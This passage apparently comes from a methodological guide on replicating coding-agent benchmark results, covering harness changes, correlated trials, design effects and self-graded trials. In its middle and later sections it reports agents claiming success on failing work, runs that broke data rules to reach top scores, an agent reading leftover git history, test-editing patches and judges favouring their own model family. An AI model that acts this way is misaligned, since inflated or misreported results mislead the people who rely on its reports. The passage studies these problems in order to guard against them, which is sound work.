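| Changing from harness X to Y raises the pass rate | Enough for the original models and tasks if both harnesses run again | Not a replication if it replaces X or Y |
| The coding agent is good at coding work beyond the benchmark | Not enough | Not enough |

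On the new-agent view, a team replicating the pass rate of a named agent can't change the agent harness. It can change the machines if the resource limits stay the same, and it can reuse the tests because they define what counts as a pass. But a mistake in a reused evaluation harness or grading script would carry over, so a team that doubts those parts has to replace them too.

Repeating an evaluation with only the harness changed is easiest to defend as sufficient when the claim is that one model beats another in any harness, because the harness shouldn't affect which model wins if the claim is true. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 20 to 27, so Opus 5.5 won in all three harnesses. The ranking of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview differed between harnesses. In mini-swe-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 tasks in two runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash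 solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 both times. With 45 tasks, chance could explain the reversal, but someone who had tested only one harness would not have seen it.

An experiment testing whether moving from harness X to harness Y raises the pass rate already includes a change of harness, so a replication has to run both X and Y again. Running a third harness tests a different claim. A different execution environment is useful because the original environment's time or memory limits may have favored one of the two harnesses. If the claim covers more than one model, changing only the runtime isn't enough. The replication also needs other models, because a harness change can affect them differently. Qwen3.8-27B did worse in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in OpenCode on the hard tasks.

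Changing the machine or the harness leaves the benchmark's tasks and tests the same, so it is not enough to independently replicate a claim about coding work beyond the benchmark.

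## Counting trials that are not independent

A log of 500 trials can contain much less evidence than 500 independent trials would. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its trials, and a team runs it twice on every task. If the first attempt at a task passes, the task is probably one of the easier ones, and the second attempt might have an 84% chance of passing. If the first attempt fails, the second might have only a 24% chance. The second round therefore partly repeats what the first round showed.

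For pass-or-fail trials, the gap between those two chances, here 0.84 − 0.24 = 0.60, equals the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. It would be 0 if every task were equally hard for the agent, and 1 if each task always gave the same result.

The two attempts in this example are linked only through the task. Trials can also affect each other directly, and people can create dependence afterwards by choosing which trials to report.

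### Where dependence comes from

| Source | Signs in the logs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts at one task | The same task identifier appears several times | Model it by treating all attempts at a task as one group |
| Tasks from one repository | Failures in one repository share an error message or a missing library | Model it by grouping tasks by repository, or use more repositories |
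| Memory or caches carried over | A container identifier repeats, or the agent opens notes or commits that the task didn't supply | Prevent it with fresh containers and empty agent memory; discard and rerun affected trials |
| A hosted model that changes between batches | The model version, response times or pass rates shift on a particular date | Alternate the agents so that a change affects both; discard a comparison if each agent ran on a different side of the change |
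| Attempts kept because they succeeded | Attempt numbers have gaps, or extra attempts follow only failures | Prevent it with a retry rule fixed in advance; restore the missing attempts or discard the score |

Modelling the dependence between trials works when the log shows which trials belong together and the dependence affects only the margin of error. Leftover files can change the score itself, as when Claude read the git history from earlier trials in Anthropic's tests. A wider margin doesn't correct an inflated score. If several trials shared a container, the team should keep the first and rerun all the others, including those that failed, because dropping only the suspicious passes would bias the score downwards.

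In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested coding agents on a single machine-learning task and compared GLM-5.3 with a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. They fixed the model names and the versions of the agent harnesses, but the hosting services could still change the models served under those names. They ran the two models on consecutive days, so an overnight change could have looked like a difference between the models.

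Two checks make that unlikely. The first and second halves of the GLM-5.3 runs had the same average score to four decimal places, and a smaller comparison with overlapping runs found a similar gain. Alternating the models throughout would have avoided the problem.

A fault at the provider can affect most of a batch in the same way. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that the company Explyt uses to test its coding assistant. The model Kimi K2.6 came last. Of 21 reviews of how it used its tools, 20 reported malformed requests, and 17 described the same mistake. *AgentLens* attributes the problem to the service that relayed the requests, not the model. If that is right, those 20 trials are closer to one observation of a faulty service than to 20 observations of a weak agent.

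Keeping attempts because they succeeded also raises the score. If the team in the opening example ran the agent once on each task, retried each failure once and reported the better result, the agent's score would rise from 60% to about 70%.

### The design effect

Let *n* be the number of tasks, *m* the number of runs of each task, *p* the pass rate and ρ the intraclass correlation. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). Differences between tasks account for ρ*p*(1 − *p*) of it, and chance differences between runs of the same task account for the remaining (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*).

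Running each task more often averages out chance, but the tasks stay as easy or as hard as they were. The variance of the overall score is therefore

ρ*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*),

which rearranges to

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/(*nm*) ] × [ 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ ].

The left-hand bracket is the variance that *nm* independent trials would give. The right-hand bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which the variance grows because trials share tasks. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect.

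Suppose an evaluation runs 100 tasks five times each, with a pass rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 500 trials are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.24/147), or 4.0 percentage points. Treating all 500 trials as independent would give 2.2 points.

The standard error of 4.0 points applies to a claim about the larger pool of tasks from which the 100 were drawn. If the claim covers only these 100 tasks, their difficulty is part of what the team is measuring and doesn't count as error. Only the chance variation between runs remains, which is 40% of the total variance, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.24/500), or about 1.4 points. This is less than the 2.2 points for independent trials because each of those trials would draw a new task, which adds variation in difficulty.

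How closely a replication should match the original score depends on whether it uses the same tasks. If a second team runs the same agent five times on the same 100 tasks, the two scores should be within about 4 points of each other 95% of the time. If the team draws 100 new tasks from the same pool, the scores could differ by 11 points through chance alone.

A team that can run 500 trials could divide them in several ways. The table gives the standard error for each, in percentage points, at the same pass rate and correlation.

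| Tasks | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Standard error for the larger pool | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 2 | 313 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 147 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 78 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for any fixed number of trials, using as many tasks as possible is best for a claim about the larger pool. Here, even unlimited runs of 100 tasks would give only as much information as 167 independent trials. But the team has to run at least some tasks twice, because single runs can't separate chance from difficulty. Without repeats, it could not estimate the correlation or the figures in the last column.

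### How large the correlation is

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation for question-answering agents, many of which had web search, and ran most of these agents 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether agents can find and combine information from several documents. Because the value depends on both the agent and the questions, a coding team can't just reuse one of these figures.

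One formula in the paper divides by the total number of trials, as if they were all independent, although the paper later warns against pooling them. This can make the standard error much too small. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-5 with web search was right in 44.2% of 1,664 trials, with a correlation of 0.629 between trials of the same question. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. But the design effect is about 41, so the trials provide about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the standard error for similar questions in general is 7.8 points.

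The correlation between repeated trials of a coding agent on the same test case can be estimated from results that Podivilov and colleagues published. They ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 cases. It passed all five runs on 15 cases, none on one case and some on the other 16. The pass counts for each case give a correlation of about 0.37, so the 160 trials provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The equivalent number is probably lower still, because the 32 cases consist of 16 scenarios, each used in two cases, one with a neutral simulated user and one with a rude one.

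### Repeated runs of a whole benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated runs here. It tested three models in two agent harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing its words). Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories, or trials.

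Across combinations, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Two runs chosen at random usually differ by less than the range, which compares the luckiest run with the unluckiest. At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model repeat itself exactly, didn't remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding and to how the serving software groups requests, among other causes. In one example at temperature 0, two runs on a Django task produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one run's reasoning turned to searching for a class, and the other's to checking the source code. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right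 place and passed.

The same data show how strongly the results of attempts at one task resemble each other. The model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness passed 34.4% of its trials at its usual temperature. If it had had a 34.4% chance of passing every task, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded on 88% of tasks, and all five on 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for the agent and others were nearly impossible.

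To plan a comparison of two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each agent needs as

2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*d* ]²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of whole-run scores and *d* is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. On SWE-bench Verified, 9 runs of both agents amount to 9,000 trials.

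This calculation uses only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so it applies only to claims about those tasks. With the pass rate and correlation from the earlier example, an agent's score on 500 tasks would have a standard error of at least 1.7 points as an estimate of its pass rate on the larger pool, however many times the team ran it. The agents in the study passed 16% to 64% of the tasks, and an agent that passes nearly all of them may need fewer runs.

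### Many runs of a single task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated one task many more times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and tried to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. In the main study, they paired each of three agent harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

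Among runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing, which was 0.0107. To estimate what a smaller study would have found, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three of these runs from one pairing with every such set from another pairing that used the same model. The weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, where chance alone would give 50%.

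They estimate that detecting the widest gaps between harnesses on the two GLM models would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. The difference between the models themselves was easier to detect. Among runs that followed the rules, GLM-5.3 scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, a gap of about seven standard errors. Even so, comparing one such run of each would have favoured the weaker model 28% of the time.

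Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke the task's rules about data. Five trained on a labelled file meant for checking results, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they had to predict. The top seven scores all came from these ten runs. Without them, the best score is 0.7695 instead of 0.8293, but the spread between the pairings' averages hardly changes. A team that kept only its best run would therefore have been especially likely to keep one that broke the rules.

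The researchers checked the final code from every run. Checking only the top scores would have missed some violations, since one of the ten runs scored 0.7116, below the starting program.

Among runs that followed the rules, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081. This is a sensible way to get a better program, provided the team chooses between attempts using separate data, as the researchers did. But the result is for an agent with three attempts, so a replication that allows only one will tend to score lower.

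Failed runs also belong in the count. GLM-5.3 produced a usable program that followed the rules in 144 of 156 runs, compared with 150 of 156 for GLM-5.3 Flash. That difference could be due to chance, but an average over only the usable programs would not show it even if it were real.

### Pseudoreplication

The million flights made each score precise to about 0.0005, but they were not a million trials of the agent. Two runs of the same pairing differed by 0.0147 on average. A team that ran two agents once each could therefore find a gap of 0.01 from run-to-run variation alone, and wrongly call it significant because it is about 20 times the scoring error.

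In 1984 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this kind of error *pseudoreplication*. It means testing the effect of a treatment with measurements that are not independent repeats of it. An ecologist who warms one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 samples from each has 100 samples but only one pond per treatment. With more samples, the ecologist could describe the two ponds more precisely, but still couldn't tell whether the warming caused the difference between them.

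Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this error for their own task by running each pairing 52 times. For a claim about coding agents in general, though, all 312 runs count as only one task, and the two warn that their study can't show how the pairings compare on other tasks.

Their scores also came from a single year of flights. When they tested the same programs on a million flights from the following year, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. Scoring more runs on the original year's flights would not have revealed these drops.

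Whole evaluations can depend on one another too. For example, the study's two model comparisons used the same GLM-5.3 Flash runs as their starting point.

### Calculating the margin of error

A team can avoid these mistakes by deciding what to count before it calculates anything.

1. Choose the unit that the claim generalises over. For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, this is the run. For similar issues in the same projects, it is the task, and for other projects it is the repository. If the unit is the run, divide the standard deviation of the whole-run scores by √*m* to get the standard error, and skip the next step.

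2. For one agent's score, calculate a clustered standard error, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for questions that come in related groups. Subtract the overall pass rate from each result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Add up these deviations within each group and call the total *D*. With *N* trials in all, the standard error is √(sum of *D*²)/*N*.

3. To compare two agents on the same tasks, subtract one agent's average from the other's on every task. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by √*n*. If the unit is the repository, apply the clustered formula to the differences instead. For a claim about these tasks only, combine the standard errors from step 1 by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

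4. Check the result with a task-level bootstrap. Draw *n* tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each time a task comes up, include all its runs by both agents. Recalculate the difference in pass rate, repeat the process 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

The AgentLens results show how step 2 works. GLM-5.1 passed 72.5% of its trials, so the expected number of passes in five runs is 3.625. *D* is 1.375 for a case with five passes and −3.625 for a case with none. The squares of *D* add up to 77.5 over the 32 cases, and √77.5/160 gives a standard error of 5.5 points. The formula for independent trials would give 3.5 points. Grouping the cases into their 16 scenarios would be safer and could raise the standard error to as much as 7.8 points, depending on how alike the two cases in each scenario are.

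The correction isn't always that large. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H.

Pairing helps because the same tasks are usually hard for both agents. Suppose both agents ran five times on the 100 tasks from the earlier example, and each agent's score has a standard error of 4.0 points. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of 5.7 points if a second laboratory had used different tasks for one of the agents, but 3.1 points if both agents ran on the same tasks and their task averages had a correlation of 0.7. For a claim about these 100 tasks only, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, and pairing doesn't reduce it further because the random variation between runs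 is independent for the two agents.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, since the formulas give almost the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for measures that are not averages over tasks, such as the cost per solved task. Resampling individual trials would wrongly treat five runs of one task as five tasks.

Clustered standard errors and bootstrap intervals tend to be too small when there are very few groups. SWE-Bench Pro's original 731 public tasks came from only 11 repositories, an average of about 66 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between tasks in the same repository would produce a design effect of about 4.3, so a single run of all 731 would give only as much information as about 170 independent trials. With so few repositories, it is safer to limit the claim to those repositories and report the score for each.

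### When nothing goes wrong

If every trial gives the same result, the usual formula puts the standard error at zero. An upper limit is more informative. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

At that rate, *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of passing without the event.

Ding and colleagues needed this formula for their test of offline grading, mentioned earlier, in which no patches that SWE-bench Pro had accepted were rejected because the network was cut off. They could evaluate 281 patches and graded each three times without the network. The change could have affected only 59 of those patches, from 25 Go tasks, so the upper limit depends on what counts as a trial.

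| What counts as one trial | Number | Upper limit | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patch | 281 | 1.1% | Misleading, because the change could not affect 222 of the patches |
| Every grading run of an affected patch | 177 | 1.7% | Misleading, because it counts each patch three times |
| Every affected patch | 59 | 4.95% | Limit on the share of patches rejected, if patches for one task are independent |
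| Every task with an affected patch | 25 | 11.29% | Limit on the share of tasks with at least one rejection, if tasks are independent |

Ding and colleagues report the last two limits, 4.95% for patches and 11.29% for tasks. These limits measure different quantities, so the second is not a corrected version of the first. If the grader had rejected one patch on every task, the rejection rate would have been 42% for patches (25 of 59) and 100% for tasks. The rate for tasks shows how many tasks the change could spoil, while estimating how often a good patch fails requires the rate for patches, with an allowance for any tendency of patches for the same task to fail together.

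Neither limit rules out the 3% rejection rate that Ding and colleagues set out to test. Ruling it out by counting patches would take 99 independent patches with no rejections. The benchmark is too small to rule it out by counting tasks, because even with no rejections on any of the 91 available Go tasks, the upper limit would have been 3.24%.

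## Handling trials graded by the agent, its model or its developer

Running more trials doesn't correct for a grader that tends to pass bad work, or for faulty hidden tests. Self-graded trials carry the first risk because the agent, its model or its developer decides whether the work passes. The table lists the grader closest to the work first.

| Who decides | Error this invites |
|---|---|
| The agent, by reporting that it has finished | It overlooks a mistake and reports success |
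| Tests that the agent wrote | The tests repeat the misunderstanding that spoiled the code |
| A judge that uses the same model | The judge misses what the agent missed, or prefers its own style |
| A judge that uses another model from the same developer | The judge prefers the work of related models, or has the same gaps from similar training |
| The developer, by publishing its own score | It chooses favourable settings or results, and looks harder for errors that lower the score |

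A grader with closer ties to the agent doesn't always make larger errors. A developer that runs a benchmark's hidden tests on its own agent may publish an accurate pass rate, while two models from different developers may both accept the same broken patch.

### The agent's own report

BOBA, the benchmark of 20-request chains described earlier, allows a large comparison of agents' reports with hidden test results. The agent submits its code when it judges a request complete. Hidden tests then run, but the agent starts the next request without seeing the result. Cuadron and Gupta call a submission that fails its own request's tests a *silent miss*. They ran ten models on 280 chains. Every submission was in effect a claim of success, but only 66% to 84% of requests passed, depending on the model.

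Those figures overstate how often an agent overlooks a mistake on a fresh task, because many of the failures followed earlier ones in the same chain. About 4% to 9% of submissions failed the hidden tests when no earlier request was still failing, compared with 17% to 39% when three or more were. Part of the increase occurs because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. An agent's claim to have finished everything would therefore be off by a few points for single requests on working code and by far more for a long unattended job, so a team can't use the same correction for both.

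Some silent misses may come from flaws in the benchmark. Language models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and people have not yet reviewed them. But the developers' patches pass every hidden test, and two models that started from the developers' code solved 78% of the requests between them.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a more extreme case from a set of 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work in every trial, and an outside check accepted 44% of those submissions.

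A grader can also rely on the agent's report without anyone noticing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined the scoring program of ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records, cleans them and submits them with a summary and a log. The program compared the number of records with the agent's own count and gave credit for logging retries, but never compared the records with the correct ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. An empty file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648. When the researchers attached a contradictory summary to the correct records, the score fell by 0.398. A list of components shared by the agent and the grader would not reveal this problem, so a replicator needs to check what evidence the grader reads as well as who wrote it.

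### Tests that the agent wrote

Because the agent decides what to test, its tests can repeat its mistakes, even though running the code makes them seem more objective than a report. Suppose the agent assumes that every year divisible by four is a leap year. It will write a date parser that accepts 29 February 1900, and probably a test that expects the parser to do so. The test will pass, although 1900 was not a leap year.

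In BOBA, passing its own tests barely lowered an agent's chance of a silent miss. Outside verdicts were more useful. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The agents could fix some mistakes that their own tests had not revealed.

An agent's tests can also be correct but irrelevant. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, describes a request to let users of a charity app split a donation between organisations. The app already had this feature, but Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure for it, and all 267 of its tests passed.

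Agents also differ in how much they test. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, asked six models to build the same small web service and recorded whether each one ran a demonstration program to try it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. A score based on agents' own tests could favour an agent that hardly tests, because it would find fewer failures.

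### Judges that use the same model or a related one

A judge shows *self-preference* if it scores its own model's output higher than equally good output from another model. *Family preference* is the same bias towards models from the judge's developer. Both are hard to measure because the work a judge scores higher may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that address this by using tasks with checkable answers or by adjusting for quality. Another method is to have judges from two developers score the same work.

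In Canedo, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code from all 90 trials on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 then rescored 30 of those trials and returned usable scores for 28.

| Developer of the model that wrote the code | Trials | Sonnet 4.6's average | GPT-5's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 7.55 | 8.22 | +0.67 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.94 | 7.94 | +1.00 |
| Google | 10 | 6.60 | 7.67 | +1.08 |

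GPT-5 gave all three groups higher scores than the other judge did, including Anthropic's, and the difference was largest for Google's. Canedo concluded that GPT-5 was more lenient and that neither judge favoured its own family.

GPT-5's leniency explains most of the differences between the judges' scores, but it raises the difference in every row and can hide a smaller preference. Subtracting one row's difference from another's removes the effect of leniency. GPT-5's scores were 0.67 points higher than Sonnet's on Anthropic's code and on average 1.04 points higher on the other code. Compared with GPT-5, Sonnet favoured Anthropic's code by about 0.4 points, as family preference would predict. With so few trials, this could easily be chance. The paper also gives an overall difference of 0.42 between the judges, while the three rows average 0.91, so its figures need checking.

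*GAUGE* (2026), which evaluates agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, uses the same subtraction and reports a clearer effect. Compared with a GPT-5.5 judge, a Claude Opus 4.8 judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The subtraction can't show whether Opus scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored the others too high. The two judges ranked the agents in much the same order (correlation 0.92), so the bias affects claims about scores more than claims about rank.

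Other studies outside coding have found differing degrees of self-preference. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, each of four judges favoured its own model family most, but the preference was much weaker in GPT-5 than in Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of self-preference. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to test its own judge on the kind of task being graded.

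OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grades the sudo L7 benchmark. It reads the record of each trial, inspects and runs the code, and applies criteria written by experienced engineers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, came fourth and sixth of the 19 on the leaderboard, with 33.9% and 31.1%. Heiner and colleagues argue that any preference for OpenAI's models did not decide the top three places, because Claude models took all three with scores between 46.1% and 52.2%. This is a good argument for those places, but it doesn't cover fifth place, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.2%. Such a preference could also have made the Claude models' lead look smaller than it was.

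Heiner and colleagues also compared three other model graders with software engineers. Each grader agreed with an engineer on 85% or 86% of 293 verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%. But when the three graders were unanimous, both engineers saw the graders' verdict before giving their own, which may have increased the agreement. The published comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Sol, and it averages over all agents. Detecting family preference in GPT-6 Sol would require separate agreement rates for OpenAI's agents and other developers' agents.

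### Judges that miss the same mistakes

A judge that doesn't favour its own model family can still fail to recognise bad code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of BOBA's ten models review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong, and each of these was paired with a correct implementation by the same model for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

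Such a judge also hides differences between agents. If it accepts a share *s* of good patches and a share *f* of bad ones, an agent whose true pass rate is *p* will appear to have a pass rate of

*f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*.

The measured gap between two agents is therefore the real gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. For the reviewers in BOBA, this factor was at most 0.15, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 1.5 points or less. Judges may do better on an ordinary mix of patches, because BOBA used requests that the same model had got both right and wrong. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges agreed with developers less often than other people did on three kinds of coding work, although the human comparison used only 30 examples.

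Choosing a judge from another developer removes one reason for bias, but the judge and the agent's model may still make the same mistakes. In BOBA, which tested ten models from four developers, all ten failed 16% of the 280 chains on the first attempt and all ten completed another 16%. If the models had succeeded and failed independently, fewer than one chain would have given a unanimous result. Some requests were harder than others, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and failing a request is different from accepting someone else's wrong answer to it. But if most models misread a request, a judge may well misread it too. *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of who developed those models.

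Before relying on a judge, a team can test it on patches with known verdicts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) did this for nearly half of its 100 tasks, using valid alternative solutions, patches that did little or nothing, and patches that cheated, for example by editing the tests. It also limited criteria judged by a language model to 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight because of possible bias.

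Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Two graders that pass everything agree on every item, but their agreement doesn't show whether either can recognise a failure.

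### Scores that developers publish

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark became a standard measure in announcements of leading models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite the results to show progress. Even when the benchmark's hidden tests decide whether each patch passes, the developer chooses the agent harness, the time limit, the number of attempts and which results to publish.

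A team's choices in grading its own model can raise the score without any dishonesty. The team is likely to look for a fault when a result is surprisingly low, but may just publish a good one. Anthropic found grading errors after its model scored low on CORE-Bench, and those errors deserved correction, but a team that investigates only low scores will tend to miss errors that help its model.

When an outside organisation runs the benchmark, the developer no longer makes these choices. The research organisation Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, using the 484 of the 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on all 500. An agent that solves 387 of the 484 scores 80.0%, but its score on the full set could be from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on the other 16 tasks. Epoch also substantially upgraded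 its agent harness in February 2026. It uses the benchmark's own tasks, which it now rates "Flawed", so the faults in those tasks affect its scores as well as the developers'.

A gap between a developer's score and an outside one can have several causes besides the developer's stake in the result. The outside team can start with the easiest check, which is regrading the developer's saved patches. If the verdicts match, the team can then rerun the agent with the developer's settings, and after that change the settings one at a time.

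### A large drop with a different cause

In *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models each wrote their own agent harnesses. According to a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about the study, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in a harness it had written, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.0% in the harnesses Opus had written. The post describes the difference as inflation from self-evaluation.

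But "self-evaluation" in this study means that a model ran the harness it had created. The benchmark graded the work both times, while the model doing the tasks changed, so the 36-point drop doesn't measure self-grading. Gemini may have been worse at the tasks, or the harness may have suited Opus better, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, the score for Qwen 3.7 Max's harnesses rose from 32.3% to 49.9% when Gemini ran them instead. Measuring self-grading would have required comparing the models' own verdicts with outside verdicts on the same trials.

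### When an outside grader measures the wrong thing

A grader with no stake in the result can still measure something other than what the claim is about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests with project maintainers' decisions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used agent runs from Epoch AI rather than from the models' developers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by agents using five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject.

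The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 47 changes. The two gaps imply that, on average, the agents passed the tests about 58% of the time and the maintainers accepted about 23% of their work before the adjustment. With those rates, the adjusted gap would be large whether the true figure for human changes were 55% (a gap of about 16 points) or 81% (about 30 points).

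Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they found that the change broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The agents didn't get the chance to respond to comments that human contributors usually get, and METR doesn't claim that they are incapable of passing review. Newer models may do better.

The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified was much too high as an estimate of how often projects would accept the agents' work, though this doesn't contradict a claim about the pass rate itself. Replacing a self-grader with the benchmark's tests would remove the conflict of interest but not this error.

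### Four ways to treat self-graded trials

| Treatment | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | Enough trials with outside grading remain | The remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the excluded ones |
| Regrade them all | The team saved the patches, and outside grading is cheap | Human review soon becomes expensive |
| Regrade a sample and correct the score | The team saved the patches, but outside grading is expensive | The correction adds uncertainty |
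| Report them separately | Nobody outside can check the trials | The bias remains unknown |

Regrading everything is the best choice when an automated test can determine whether the agent succeeded. It usually costs much less than running the agents again. Excluding the trials is safer than including them uncorrected, but the team should report which tasks this removes. For example, if an agent graded itself only on private projects, the remaining score applies only to public ones.

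Reporting self-graded results separately is useful when they are secondary. Cuadron and Gupta used language models to classify the causes of failures in BOBA, and they present these labels as indicative. Their main results use hidden tests.

### Regrading a sample

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, claims success on 80 and admits failure on 20. An outside grader checks 40 of the 80 claims, chosen at random, and 30 of them hold. It also checks all 20 admitted failures and finds that one of them passes. The corrected score is

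(80 × 30/40 + 1)/100 = 61%.

Pooling the checked trials would give the wrong pass rate, 31 out of 60 or 52%, because the 60 include every admitted failure but only half of the claimed successes. Each group has to be weighted by its share of all trials. Jarmak makes the same point about samples that deliberately over-represent rare cases.

The 20 failures add no sampling error, since the grader checked all of them. Let *N* be the number of trials, *C* the number of claimed successes, *c* the number of claims checked and *h* the share of those that hold. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

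(*C*/*N*) × √[ (1 − *c*/*C*) × *h*(1 − *h*)/(*c* − 1) ].

Here the error is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.1875/39), or 3.9 percentage points. The factor 1 − *c*/*C* reduces it because only half of the claims are still unchecked.

A rival agent, graded entirely by outsiders, scored 65% on the same 100 tasks. The first agent leads by 15 points on the raw figures but trails by 4 after the correction, with a 95% interval from about 12 points behind to 4 points ahead. The sample is too small to show which agent did better.

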